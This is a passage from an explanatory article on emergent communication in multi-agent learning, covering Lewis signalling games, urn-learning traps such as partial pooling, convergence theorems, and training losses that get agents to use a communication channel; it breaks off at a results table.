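# Emergent communication among learning agents, and trust-based social learning as a way to speed it up

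## How agents can learn to signal to each other

Emergent communication is a protocol that agents develop through learning, without anyone assigning meanings to the signals in advance. The agents may be programs in a simulation, robots, or idealised animals in a biologist's model, as long as they observe something, act, and adjust what they do based on the results. A protocol consists of a mapping from what a sender observes to the signals it sends, and a mapping from those signals to what a receiver does. In *Emergent Language*, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 publications on the subject and describe a change in the purpose of the research. Early researchers mostly wanted to explain where human language came from, while more recent ones want artificial agents to coordinate better by communicating, eventually perhaps with people as well.

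In most of this work, each agent learns alone by trial and error. Weinberg (2025), in *Trust-Based Social Learning for Communication (TSLEC) Protocol Evolution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this is slow and may end in a poor protocol, and proposes that agents teach one another, with each learner adopting more from the peers it has come to trust. People who build or judge such systems need to know when learning from trusted peers gives faster or better protocols than learning alone. This is hard to settle because "better" can mean more than one thing, as a very small game shows.

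### The signalling game

The game comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), which asks how language could have begun. Words have their meanings by convention, but people could hardly have met to agree on the first conventions, since they would have needed a language to do so. Bertrand Russell had already mocked the idea of "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention*, 2007). *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (Huttegger, 2007) credits Lewis with the insight that a convention can arise without agreement, as the stable outcome of repeated dealings between parties who gain by coordinating.

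The smallest version has two states, two signals and two acts. A state is the fact about the world that matters to the players, either A or B, and each comes up half the time. The sender sees the state and sends signal 1 or signal 2. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and performs act A or act B. If the act fits the state, both players get a reward of 1; if not, both get 0. (A reward is the number that an agent learns to increase.) For example, a lookout who can see whether a parcel is in the left or right bay could use a lamp or a bell to signal to a porter who can't see it.

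A policy is an agent's rule for what to do in every situation it may meet. The sender has four policies here. It can send a different signal in each state, in either of two ways, or it can always send the same one of the two signals. The receiver also has four policies. Of the sixteen combinations of sender and receiver policies, two get every case right, and Lewis called these signalling systems.

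| | Sender in state A | Sender in state B | Receiver on signal 1 | Receiver on signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signalling system | signal 1 | signal 2 | act A | act B |
| Second signalling system | signal 2 | signal 1 | act B | act A |

A protocol's success rate is the probability of state A times the chance of the right act in it, plus the same product for state B. For either signalling system this gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. If the sender instead uses signal 1 in both states, the receiver learns nothing about the state. If the receiver then always performs act A, the pair scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. If it performs act A with probability *q*, the pair scores ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*), which is also ½ for every *q*. Using one signal for several states is called pooling, and in this game complete pooling does no better than having no signals at all. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a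 Markov Decision Process?*, works through the same example and puts the entire gain from communication at 0.5.

Huttegger gives the scores of all sixteen combinations:

| Sender's policy | 1 → act A, 2 → act B | 1 → act B, 2 → act A | always act A | always act B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → 1, B → 2 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| A → 2, B → 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| always 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| always 2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

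In the two cells with zeros, the sender distinguishes the states perfectly and the receiver responds to every signal consistently, but every act is wrong because the two players match signals to states differently. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, points out that these signals still carry as much information about the state and the coming act as they do in a signalling system.

An equilibrium is a combination of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its own policy while the other keeps to its. Both signalling systems are equilibria, and firm ones, because anyone who deviates alone loses by it: a receiver who leaves the first system and always performs act A brings the score down from 1 to ½. But the four cells in the bottom right corner are equilibria too. There the sender sends one signal regardless and the receiver performs one act regardless. If the sender alone starts to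 distinguish the states, the receiver is still ignoring it and the score stays at ½. If the receiver alone starts to pay attention, it finds nothing in the signals to attend to. Each is already doing as well as it can against the other, so a protocol can be stable and useless at once. (With three or more states there are also in-between cases, where some states share a signal and others have their own.)

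### Why the difficulty is agreement

Skyrms (2008) stresses in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* that signals in this game have no intrinsic meaning, so nothing about signal 1 suits it to state A. Swapping the signals in both the sender's and the receiver's mappings leaves the payoff of any good protocol unchanged. With *n* states and *n* signals there are *n*! perfect protocols, which is two for two states, six for three, and 3,628,800 for ten.

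A designer who controlled both players could pick any of the perfect protocols. Two separate agents have to settle on the same one, with no prior language in which to discuss it. Lewis thought that one option might stand out. His example was a traveller who finds quicksand and warns others by planting a scarecrow in it up to the chest. Huttegger objects that the next person must already see a scarecrow as standing for a person, which is part of the understanding that needs explaining. In any case, the game is symmetrical by design, so neither signalling system stands out. This is the hardest case for the emergence of meaning, and it is also a fair description of two computer programs connected by a channel of arbitrary symbols.

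### Learning by trial and error

Lewis's players were rational and knew a great deal about each other. Skyrms replaced these assumptions with evolution and simple learning, a change that *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* also takes as its starting point. One of Skyrms's models uses urns and balls. The sender has an urn for each state, with balls for signal 1 and signal 2. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls for act A and act B. Each player chooses by drawing a ball from the urn for the state or signal it observes. The players then put the balls back, and if they succeeded, each adds another ball of the same kind.

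Suppose every urn starts with one ball of each kind, so that the pair succeeds half the time, and that in the first round the state is A, the sender happens to send signal 1, and the receiver happens to choose act A. The sender now sends signal 1 in state A with probability ⅔, and the receiver answers signal 1 with act A with probability ⅔. Their chance of success in state A rises to ⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ½, or about 0.61. In state B it falls to ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ½, or about 0.42, because the receiver now favours act A after signal 1. The overall chance of success rises slightly, from 0.5 to 0.514. When the pair does succeed in state B, it uses signal 2 three times in five, which reinforces the system where signal 1 means A and signal 2 means B. If the pair had happened to succeed with signal 2 in state A instead, the signals would have started to acquire the opposite meanings.

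Skyrms cites a proof that such learning reaches a signalling system with probability one in this game if the states are equally likely. In their survey of earlier models in *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling*, Spike, Stadler and colleagues (2016) note that this guarantee no longer holds when there are more states.

The urn players are independent learners. Each updates only from its own observations and rewards, and treats the other as part of its environment. Designers like this method because they can take a learning algorithm made for a single agent and run one copy per agent. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the method falsely assumes a fixed environment. In the worked round, the sender's chance of success in state B fell from 0.5 to 0.42 because the receiver had changed, even though the sender's urn for state B had not. Garrido-Merchán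 observes that treating a partner as part of the environment is correct if the partner's policy is fixed, but fails when both agents are learning.

Peters and colleagues report that interest in the field rose sharply between 2016 and 2018, as researchers turned to neural networks that learn from reward. *The rise and evolution of a referential code* (2026) highlights 2017 work by Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, whose networks developed protocols of discrete symbols in cooperative games about identifying an object. These networks were far more capable than urn-based learners, but they were still playing a recognisable form of Lewis's game.

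### Speed, quality and shared meaning

Someone who builds a system of this kind may want the agents to settle on a protocol quickly, to end up with a high success rate, or to use signals that mean the same thing to an agent that was not there during training. A system that meets one of these goals often does not meet the others.

Even in the two-state game, agents can converge quickly on a poor result. A pair that immediately settles on always sending one signal and performing one act will keep scoring ½, while another pair may take a thousand rounds to converge but then score 1. A measure of speed therefore needs the same target score for every system under comparison; "time until the score stops rising" would favour the first pair. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), mathematical work on how signalling arises usually leaves the rate of convergence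 unanalysed, and nothing guarantees that the agents reach the best of the many equilibria. Even a proof that learning succeeds with probability one does not establish how long it will take.

Shared meaning is easier to overlook because agents can score perfectly in training without it. If one pair learns the first signalling system and another pair, trained separately, learns the second, both pairs score 1. But a sender from one pair and a receiver from the other score 0, in one of the cells where perfectly consistent players get everything wrong. Garrido-Merchán uses a similar example to show that the average reward across training runs carries no information about this failure. If chance decides which system each pair learns, half of all such mixed pairs will match and half will clash, for an average of ½, which is what strangers would score with no channel. *Expected Return Symmetries*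 (2025) describes this as a common result of training agents only with each other, where they form arbitrary conventions that work only within the group.

Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, measured how large the gap can be. The agents communicated by drawing. A sender saw an image and sketched it in straight strokes, and a receiver used the sketch to pick the matching image out of ten, so guessing would succeed one time in ten. Kim trained sixteen groups in isolation from each other and stopped each group once its members understood one another 95 per cent of the time on images of handwritten digits. Single agents trained by communicating with themselves had a success rate of 0.229 with strangers, compared with 0.898 for agents from groups of 256. The small and large groups did equally well by the usual measure, success with training partners, because Kim had trained them all to the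 same level.

Larger groups achieved this improvement more slowly, at least when counting all the training the group needed, which grew roughly in proportion to its size. On small colour photographs, a harder task, Kim stopped training at 60 per cent success within the group, and success with strangers rose only from 15.7 per cent for lone agents to 46.0 per cent for groups of 64. The same improvement may not occur with arbitrary symbols such as signal 1 and signal 2, which don't resemble what they stand for. A sketch can resemble its object, and Kim found that larger groups drew sketches that looked more like the images. That resemblance gives separate groups something in common to converge on, much as Lewis's scarecrow would have done.

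A population can also agree on signals that carry no information. If every agent sends signal 1 whatever it sees and every receiver always performs act A, a newcomer trained in the same habit will fit in perfectly, but the protocol will be useless. Spike and colleagues therefore require a working system of signals to be both agreed on by the population and informative.

### Learning from other agents

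Social learning means learning from what other agents do, teach or achieve, as well as from one's own rewards. Spike and colleagues point out that people learn words this way, by observing how others use them, but most animals, as far as anyone knows, do not learn the form of their calls from each other. An artificial agent might copy the signal a peer uses for some state, accept explicit instruction, or adopt the policy of the peer that has been scoring best.

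In the two-state game, a newcomer who copies an established pair skips the early trial and error and ends up with the same labels as the pair, which independent learning leaves to chance. But copying transmits a pooled protocol just as faithfully as a good one, and it can even make things worse if the learner has several teachers. Suppose an agent learns how to send from a teacher who uses the first signalling system and how to respond from a teacher who uses the second. Although both teachers always succeeded with their own partners, two agents taught this way will misunderstand each other every time.

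So a learner needs some way to choose its teachers, such as a trust score. This is a number that an agent keeps for each peer, and it determines how far the agent adopts what that peer teaches. If the score follows the peer's rewards, it can steer learners away from a teacher stuck at ½ and towards one who earns 1. But it can't help a learner choose between two teachers from separately trained pairs that use different signalling systems, because both teachers earn 1.

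## Why independent learners settle on poor protocols in simple signalling games

Two urn learners facing two equally likely states always develop a signalling system. With three states they sometimes fail, and with eight they usually do, even though there are enough signals for each state to have its own and both players always earn the same reward. The problem starts with their simple learning rule.

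### The rule and its first few rounds

Economists call the urn rule Roth–Erev learning, after Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, who tested it as a model of how people behave in games. An agent picks each option with a probability proportional to the reward that option has earned so far. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014) point out in *Some dynamics of signaling games* that a player needs to observe only its own rewards and need not know that anyone else is playing. This makes the rule a very pure case of independent learning.

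With more states, the urns work as they did in the two-state game. The sender has one urn for each state, the receiver has one urn for each signal, and each urn starts with one ball of every kind.

Both players gain a ball in exactly the same rounds, so a single table can record all the urns. Let *V*(*i*, *j*) be 1 plus the number of successes so far in which the state was *i* and the signal was *j*. The sender's urn for state *i* is then row *i* of the table, and the receiver's urn for signal *j* is column *j*. The choice probabilities are:

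P(signal *j*, given state *i*) = *V*(*i*, *j*) / [sum of row *i*]

P(act *i*, given signal *j*) = *V*(*i*, *j*) / [sum of column *j*]

Take three equally likely states A, B and C, three signals, and a table full of ones. The pair succeeds a third of the time. Here is one way that the first four successes could go (failures in between change nothing, so they can be left out):

| Successful round | Chance of these draws in that state | Count that rises to 2 | Overall success rate afterwards |
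|---|---|---|---|
| State B, signal 3, act B | ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9 | *V*(B, 3) | 0.343 |
| State C, signal 3, act C | ⅓ × ¼ = 1/12 | *V*(C, 3) | 0.341 |
| State A, signal 1, act A | ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9 | *V*(A, 1) | 0.358 |
| State A, signal 2, act A | ¼ × ⅓ = 1/12 | *V*(A, 2) | 0.363 |

The problem starts in the second row. After the first success, the receiver's urn for signal 3 holds two balls for act B and one each for A and C. In state C, the chance of sending signal 3 and succeeding is therefore 1/12, slightly lower than the 1/9 for each of the other two signals. But 3 in 11 of the successes in state C at that point would still come from signal 3. When one does, the sender becomes more likely to use signal 3 in state C, although an earlier success had already linked that signal to state B. The overall success rate dips a little, then climbs again. After four successes, the sender favours signals 1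 and 2 in state A, and signal 3 in both B and C.

Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, traces this to the separate urns. A sender in state C draws only from the urn for C, so what it has learned about using signal 3 in state B doesn't affect the draw. The receiver's urn does reflect the conflict between the two uses of signal 3, but only as a somewhat lower chance of success.

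### A stable protocol that confuses two states

Suppose the pair carries on in the same direction until only the favoured options matter. In state A the sender uses signal 1 with probability *p* and signal 2 with probability 1 − *p*. In B and C it always uses signal 3. The receiver answers signals 1 and 2 with act A, and answers signal 3 with act B with probability *q* and act C with probability 1 − *q*. This is partial pooling: a stable protocol in which some states share a signal, so that the receiver cannot tell them apart. Its success rate is

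⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × *q* + ⅓ × (1 − *q*) = ⅔

whatever *p* and *q* may be.

The sender can't improve on this protocol alone. It already succeeds every time in state A, and in B and C only signal 3 ever produces the right act, since signals 1 and 2 both produce act A. *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) gives an example, with *p* and *q* both at ½, in which the sender switches to a separate signal for each state while the receiver doesn't change. The pair still succeeds every time in state A, but it succeeds half the time in the state that keeps signal 3 and never in the other, so its overall success rate drops from ⅔ to ½.

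The receiver can't improve alone either. Signals 1 and 2 come only from state A, so act A is the right response to both. Signal 3 comes equally often from states B and C, so any mixture of acts B and C does equally well.

To escape, both players would have to change together. The sender would keep signal 1 for state A and move state C to signal 2, while the receiver would answer signal 2 with act C and signal 3 always with act B. The pair would then succeed every time. If only the receiver changed, with *p* at ½, success would fall to ½, just as it does when only the sender changes. The pair has no spare signal for C because signal 2 duplicates signal 1. Huttegger and colleagues count this lack of unused signals among the defining features of partial pooling, since it means the players can't start a better convention without lowering their success at first.

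Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, prints the contents of the urns from a run that ended this way after a million plays. With the signals renumbered to match the example, the table is:

| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 186,293 | 146,829 | 3 |
| State B | 1 | 1 | 206,214 |
| State C | 2 | 1 | 126,805 |

Here *p* is 0.56 and *q* is 0.62. The total minus the nine starting balls gives 666,140 successes in a million plays, or almost exactly ⅔. For signal 2 to start to mean C, the state must be C, the sender must draw the only ball for signal 2 from an urn of 126,808, and the receiver must draw the only ball for act C from an urn of 146,831. That happens about once in 56 billion plays, and it would add one ball to each of those two urns.

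### How often learners get caught

Barrett ran the game 1,000 times for each number of states, with a million plays per run and equally likely states, and counted a run as a failure if its success rate ended below 0.8. With three states, 9.6 per cent of runs failed, compared with 21.9 per cent with four and 59.4 per cent with eight. The three-state failures all ended near ⅔ and the four-state failures near ¾. Every run did better than chance, so the agents always learned some sort of code.

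The eight-state failure rate does not fit the stated cut-off, however. If two of eight states share a signal and the rest are fine, the agents succeed (6 + 1)/8 of the time, or 0.875, which is above 0.8. Barrett reports that the final success rate was below 0.75 in 4.6 per cent of runs, between 0.75 and 0.875 in 54.8 per cent, and higher in 40.6 per cent. The first two figures add up to the reported failure rate of 59.4 per cent, so he must have placed the cut at ⅞. A cut at 0.8 would probably have given a failure rate nearer 5 per cent, because most of the flawed runs confused just one pair of states. Barrett and Zollman repeat the three failure rates with the 0.8 cut-off, so later work could easily repeat the mismatch. A pass mark must be above (*n* − 1)/*n*, the score of a protocol with a single confused pair, to count such protocols as failures.

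The trend with size continues in *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021), where simulated urn learners with ten states almost never reach a signalling system. These rates depend on the details of the learning rule. Barrett and Zollman note that the traps are considerably less likely when starting weights are much smaller than the reward, apparently because agents then explore more at the beginning. Punishing failures, forgetting old successes and adding spare signals also help.

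### Slow runs and stuck runs

A pair with a low success rate after a million plays may be learning slowly rather than stuck in a trap. In Barrett's two-state game, which has no traps of this kind, three of 1,000 runs were still below 0.8 at that point, but all three eventually approached a signalling system.

Part of the slowness comes from the arithmetic of the urns. One ball added to an urn of two changes the next draw a great deal, and one ball added to an urn of 100,000 changes it hardly at all. Early luck therefore has a large effect, and later experience takes a long time to undo it. To separate slow runs from stuck ones, Barrett varied the length of the four-state game:

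| Plays per run | Runs | Share below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 95.1% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 32.1% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 21.9% |
| 10 million | 100 | 17% |
| 100 million | 100 | 19% |

Most of the failures disappear between 1,000 and 10,000 plays, and the share of failed runs barely changes after 100,000. The last two figures come from 100 runs each, so chance alone could shift them by about four points, and they give no good reason to think the share is still falling. If about a fifth of all runs are permanently stuck, then roughly three quarters of the runs below the mark at 1,000 plays only needed more time.

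The early rows make learning look a bit slower than it is, because Barrett's success rate covers the whole run, including the early mistakes. Even so, urn learning is slow compared with other simple rules. Catteeuw and Manderick (2014) describe a rule that always reaches a signalling system, and predict that it needs about *N*³ interactions for *N* equally likely states, or about 64 for four states.

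A method that only speeds up learning, whether or not it uses teachers, would bring agents to the later rows of Barrett's table sooner, but would still leave about one pair in five unable to tell two of the four states apart. Reducing that fraction would require a method that changes which protocols the agents settle on.

### Rare states disappear first

So far each state has come up equally often. Real systems are seldom like that, and Barrett found that uneven frequencies make matters a good deal worse. He ran the three-state game 100 times for each of five distributions, again with a million plays per run:

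| Frequencies of A, B and C | Runs reaching a signalling system | Other runs | Success rate with no signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 92 | 8 at ⅔ | ⅓ |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69 | 31 at 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42 | 58 at 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12 | 80 at 0.8, 8 at 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0 | 63 at 0.9, 37 at 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last column is the score of a receiver that ignores all signals and always performs the act for the most common state. In the bottom row, 37 runs did no better than this receiver, even though their success rate of 0.8 would look respectable in a report.

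Barrett and Zollman explain that when state C comes up eight times in ten, most early successes are in C, whatever signal the sender used. Balls for act C pile up in all the receiver's urns, and several signals come to stand for C. Failures don't remove balls under this rule, so those balls stay in the urns. Shearer adds that merging a rare state with another loses little, since the pair rarely needs a separate signal for it. Even the two-state game loses its guarantee when the states are not equally likely. *Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) describes simulations of this case in which the receiver sometimes ended up ignoring the signal.

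This is a problem for alarms and similar signals, because danger is usually the rare state. Learners may therefore be most likely to merge it with another state, even though the designer installed the channel to report danger.

### What mathematicians have proved

Argiento and colleagues proved the guarantee for two equally likely states. If every urn starts with one ball of each kind, each of the two signalling systems emerges with probability ½. The game also has useless equilibria, so the proof has to show that the learners cannot end up in one.

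One formula from the proof makes the reason fairly clear. Write the table of counts as *a*, *b* in the row for state A and *c*, *d* in the row for state B. The chance of success on the next play is

½ + (*ad* − *bc*)² / (2 × *R*₁ × *R*₂ × *C*₁ × *C*₂)

where the *R*s are the row sums and the *C*s are the column sums. After a single success the counts might be 2, 1, 1 and 1. The formula then gives ½ + 1/72, which is the 0.514 of the two-state example.

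The second term is a square, so it is never negative. It is zero only when *ad* = *bc*, meaning the sender uses the two signals in the same proportions in both states, so the signals carry no information. Argiento and colleagues show that this balance is unstable. Random draws keep pushing the counts away from it, and once *ad* and *bc* differ, learning tends to widen the gap. An initial imbalance in either direction leads towards one of the two perfect codes.

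They could not say whether the same holds for three states. Their simulations sometimes seemed to settle into partial pooling, but learning was so slow that they doubted these were real end points, so they left the question open. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) answered it in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, with results that cover any number of equally likely states and any number of signals.

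The main tool is a quantity *H*, which they call the communication potential. For each state and signal, multiply the probability that the sender uses that signal in that state by the probability that the receiver answers it with the right act. Then add up the products over all pairs:

*H* = Σ *V*(*i*, *j*)² / (*R*ᵢ × *C*ⱼ)

*H* is the expected number of states the pair would get right if each came up once. Dividing it by the number of states gives the success rate. *H* is at least 1, and at most the number of states or the number of signals, whichever is smaller. In the three-state example, *H* starts at 1 and rises to 1.09 after the four successes, which gives the earlier success rate of 0.363. *H* is 2 for the protocol that confuses B and C, and 3 for a signalling system.

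Hu and colleagues first prove that, given the present contents of the urns, the expected value of *H* after the next play is at least its present value. A single play can still lower *H*, as the second success in the worked example did. Because *H* never falls on average and has a ceiling, it must converge to a limit, but that limit may be a local maximum below the highest value *H* can take.

To see why learning stops there, look at one pairing of a state with a signal. Hu and colleagues define its efficiency as

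*T* × *V*(*i*, *j*) / (*R*ᵢ × *C*ⱼ)

where *T* is the total of all the counts. On average, a pairing's share of the total grows if its efficiency is above *H* and shrinks if it is below. In Barrett's pooled run, the four busy pairings all have an efficiency of about 2, which is also the value of *H*, so none gains on the others. The pairing that could rescue the protocol, state C with signal 2, has an efficiency of about 0.00004. It would be excellent if both players used it, but each player's choices follow what has paid so far, and so far it hasn't paid.

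The second theorem is that the proportions of balls always converge to the set of points where this average movement stops. The third identifies flawed protocols in that set that the learners can reach. If we draw a line between each state and every signal the sender keeps using in that state, the lines divide the states and signals into separate groups. Urn learning has a nonzero probability of ending in any pattern where every state and signal has a line and each group contains exactly one state or exactly one signal. For example, state A could form one group with signals 1 and 2, and signal 3 could form another with states B and C. The theorem also implies that, in such an outcome, any pairing outside the pattern succeeds only a finite number of times.

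Each group contributes exactly 1 to *H*, so the final success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of states. With three states and three signals, nine patterns have two groups and score ⅔, and six have three groups and are perfect. With four states there can be two groups, for a score of ½. Barrett never saw that happen, and he conjectured that urn learners with enough signals never settle below ½. The theorem contradicts this conjecture, because with five states, one state could have four of the signals while the other four states share the fifth, for a score of ⅖. Such outcomes may be so rare that none would appear in a thousand runs. The theorem doesn't give the probability of each pattern, so those estimates still come only from simulations.

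Huttegger and colleagues report the same traps outside urn models, in models where successful strategies spread through a population. Shearer proves that a different reward-based rule reaches a signalling system for any number of states, however unequal their frequencies, so the game itself doesn't make the traps inevitable.

### Telling a slow run from a stuck one

Someone observing a real pair of agents has a log of successes and failures and, if they planned ahead, a record of which signal the sender used in each state. They should calculate the success rate over recent rounds, because an average over all rounds will keep rising long after the protocol has stopped changing. They should also compare the rate at tenfold intervals, such as at 10,000 and 100,000 plays. Urn learning slows down as experience accumulates, so a flat stretch from 90,000 to 100,000 plays is weak evidence that the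 protocol has settled.

When states are equally likely, a success rate that levels off at a fraction such as ⅔ for three states, ¾ for four or ⅞ for eight is a warning that two states may share a signal. Separate success rates for each state give clearer evidence, because the rates for two states that share a signal add up to about 1. In Barrett's pooled run, they were 62 per cent for B and 38 per cent for C.

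But the log can mislead, because a protocol that time will cure can have the same success rate as one that it won't. Imagine two pairs, each with 6,000 successes in the last 9,000 plays, and count the successes by state and signal:

| | First pair: signals 1, 2, 3 | Second pair: signals 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 1,500, 1,500, 0 | 3,000, 0, 0 |
| State B | 0, 0, 1,500 | 0, 750, 750 |
| State C | 0, 0, 1,500 | 0, 750, 750 |

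The first pair is in the trap. The second pair has given A its own signal and uses signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for B and C. It has the same *H* of 2, but its second group contains two states and two signals, an arrangement that Hu and colleagues show is unstable. B and C are in effect playing their own two-state game, in which neither signal has yet come to favour either state. If the sender starts to use signal 2 six times in ten for B and signal 3 six times in ten for C, and the receiver's answers shift to match, success in those states rises from 0.50 to 0.52. The gain is small at first because it grows with the square of the imbalance, so a pair can stay in this arrangement for a long time and look stuck.

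In the table, it is a bad sign when two states share one signal and neither has another, especially if some other state has two signals to itself. If two states share the same two signals, the learners may still separate them with more training.

Low success can also result from having too few signals. When Barrett gave three states only two signals, all 200 runs approached a success rate of ⅔, the highest rate possible with two signals. Neither more training nor a better learning rule would help in that case.

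The theorems offer no guarantee for agents built from neural networks, and the table of counts is only suggestive. A more direct check is to supply half of a good protocol and see whether the agents can learn the rest. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) reports such an experiment, designed to distinguish three explanations for failure: the channel could not represent a useful protocol, the agents could not discover one, or they discovered one and then lost it. The researchers first trained a receiver with a scripted sender that used a fixed two-bit code, and this pair scored 0.936. They then kept the trained receiver and replaced the script with a sender that had to learn. The new pair came within 0.079 of that score, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The channel was evidently adequate, and the researchers concluded that agents starting from scratch had failed to discover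 a good protocol. However, the new pair had also inherited movement skills from the earlier training and had twice as many training steps in total, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the trained receiver.

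## Getting individual learners to use a channel well

Urn learners caught in a trap still share some kind of code. Neural networks that learn from reward often finish training without one, with the sender's messages close to random and the receiver ignoring them. Designers can address both failures while each agent still learns alone, mostly by changing a few lines of the learning rule. Any scheme in which agents teach each other should be compared with learners that have these changes, since learners without them are easy to beat.

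### Why a channel can stay unused

If state A occurs in 60 per cent of rounds of the two-state game and state B in 40 per cent, the receiver's best policy without signals is always to perform act A. Suppose the sender begins to distinguish the states slightly, sending signal 2 in 55 per cent of B rounds and 45 per cent of A rounds. After signal 2, the state is still more often A (0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 of all rounds, against 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22), so the receiver still does best to perform act A after either signal. Switching to act B after signal 2 helps only if the sender uses that signal in more than 60 per cent of B rounds and less than 40 per cent of A rounds. The sender has no reason to go that far, because its reward doesn't depend on which signal it sends while the receiver ignores them.

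This is the joint exploration problem: a sender gains nothing by being informative until receivers listen, and they have no reason to listen until its messages are informative. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) point out in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that slight use of the channel by one agent may not give the other a reason to start using it. When the task has a single best policy without communication, as in the example, a receiver is right to ignore messages that are close enough to random.

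When the states are equally likely, faint signals help only slightly. If the sender chooses the right signal with probability ½ + *s* and the receiver chooses the right act with probability ½ + *r*, the pair succeeds with probability ½ + 2*sr*. When *s* and *r* are both 0.01, that probability is 0.5002, and a learner would need a great many rounds to notice the difference from ½. The sender's gain from raising *s* is proportional to *r*, which measures how far the receiver already listens, and the receiver's gain from raising *r* is likewise proportional to *s*.

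Designers often make this worse by giving agents an entropy bonus, a small reward for unpredictable choices that is meant to encourage exploration. Entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is zero for a certain choice and ln *n* for an even choice among *n* options. With two signals, an even choice has an entropy of 0.693 and a 60-to-40 split has 0.673. If a sender moves from an even choice to a 60-to-40 split while the receiver ignores it, the sender gains no reward from the task and loses part of its bonus, so learning pushes it back towards random signals. Eccles and colleagues often saw agents fail to use the channel at all, although agents that began to use it found at least a locally good protocol.

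### Passing gradients through the channel

An early approach let the sender learn directly from the receiver's mistakes. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared two methods, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) and differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL). RIAL treats a message as another action. The sender's network estimates how much reward each message will bring, and training corrects the estimate using the reward that follows. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a practical version in which the agents share their parameters, so only one network needs training. But the sender still learns only from the team's score, which may be low because the receiver made a mistake.

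DIAL supplies the missing feedback. Networks learn from gradients, which show how to change each of a network's numbers to reduce an error. During training, DIAL replaces the message with a direct connection from the sender's output to the receiver's input, so the receiver's error yields a gradient for the sender too. The sender can then adjust its message in the direction that would have reduced that error, instead of finding a better message by trial and error. DIAL also learns binary codes, so a vocabulary of 1,000 messages needs ten outputs instead of a thousand.

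This method makes the agents less independent, because somebody has to run both networks together and carry errors from one agent into the other's parameters. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that this improves performance, but object that it in effect models several agents as a single entity. A company that trains a whole fleet of robots can use the method, but it doesn't work for agents that have different owners or that keep learning separately after deployment.

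### Two losses that get the channel into use

Eccles and colleagues kept RIAL's independent training and added a term to each agent's loss, the quantity that training reduces. The sender's term favours positive signalling, or messages that depend on what the sender observed. The receiver's term favours positive listening, or actions that depend on the message received. In the formula ½ + 2*sr*, each term moves one of the two tilts away from zero, even if the other is still zero.

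The obvious goal for the sender is to maximise the information that its messages carry about its observations:

information = entropy of messages overall − average entropy of messages given the observation

A sender that uses two signals equally often, but always the same one in each state, reaches the maximum of 0.693. Training on this quantity directly gave poor results. Eccles and colleagues suspect that a sender close to the maximum can't revise its code gradually. To move from signal 1 to signal 2 in some state, it has to pass through an even split, which is where the penalty for unpredictability is highest. They therefore set a target for the second entropy:

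loss = −(entropy overall) + λ × (entropy given the observation − target)²

The number λ sets the balance between the two parts. They typically used a target of about half the maximum entropy, and the exact value made little difference. With 20 messages, half the maximum is about as unpredictable as an even choice among four or five. (Anyone who copies the method should start from the formula. The published pseudo-code leaves out a minus sign in the second entropy, and taken literally it would push the sender towards complete predictability, which the target is there to prevent.)

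The receiver's term compares what the receiver does with what it would do if it had no messages. To estimate the latter, the same network runs on the same history with zeros in place of the messages, and learns to predict the receiver's actual choices. The loss is then

loss = −Σ |P(act, given history and messages) − P(act, given history alone)|

with the sum running over all acts. Suppose the two signals are equally common, and the receiver performs act A nine times in ten after signal 1 and once in ten after signal 2. The estimate without messages is ½ for each act, and the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. A receiver that ignores the signals scores 0.

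A receiver with the opposite habits would also score 0.8, even if that made it wrong nine times in ten. The sender's term has a similar flaw, because a sender can be very informative about something that doesn't matter to the task. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the extra terms only have to get the agents using the channel, after which the ordinary reward can shape a protocol.

### Adding digits and hunting treasure

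In the first test, the sender saw an image of a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 messages. The receiver saw the message and a different digit, and had to name the sum of the two digits. Both got a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Without communication, the receiver can only guess the sender's digit, so it is right about one time in ten.

The second test, Treasure Hunt, used a grid with four vertical tunnels and a treasure at the bottom of one of them. One agent moved along a corridor just below the tunnels, where it could see the treasure but not reach it. The other could go down the tunnels from above but saw only a few squares around itself. The first agent could send one of five symbols at every step. Each time the second agent reached the treasure, both got a reward of 1 and a new treasure appeared in a random tunnel.

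Each row of results comes from 50 runs per task:

| Extra loss | Digits: runs that used the channel | Treasure Hunt: runs that used the channel | Treasure Hunt: average final reward |
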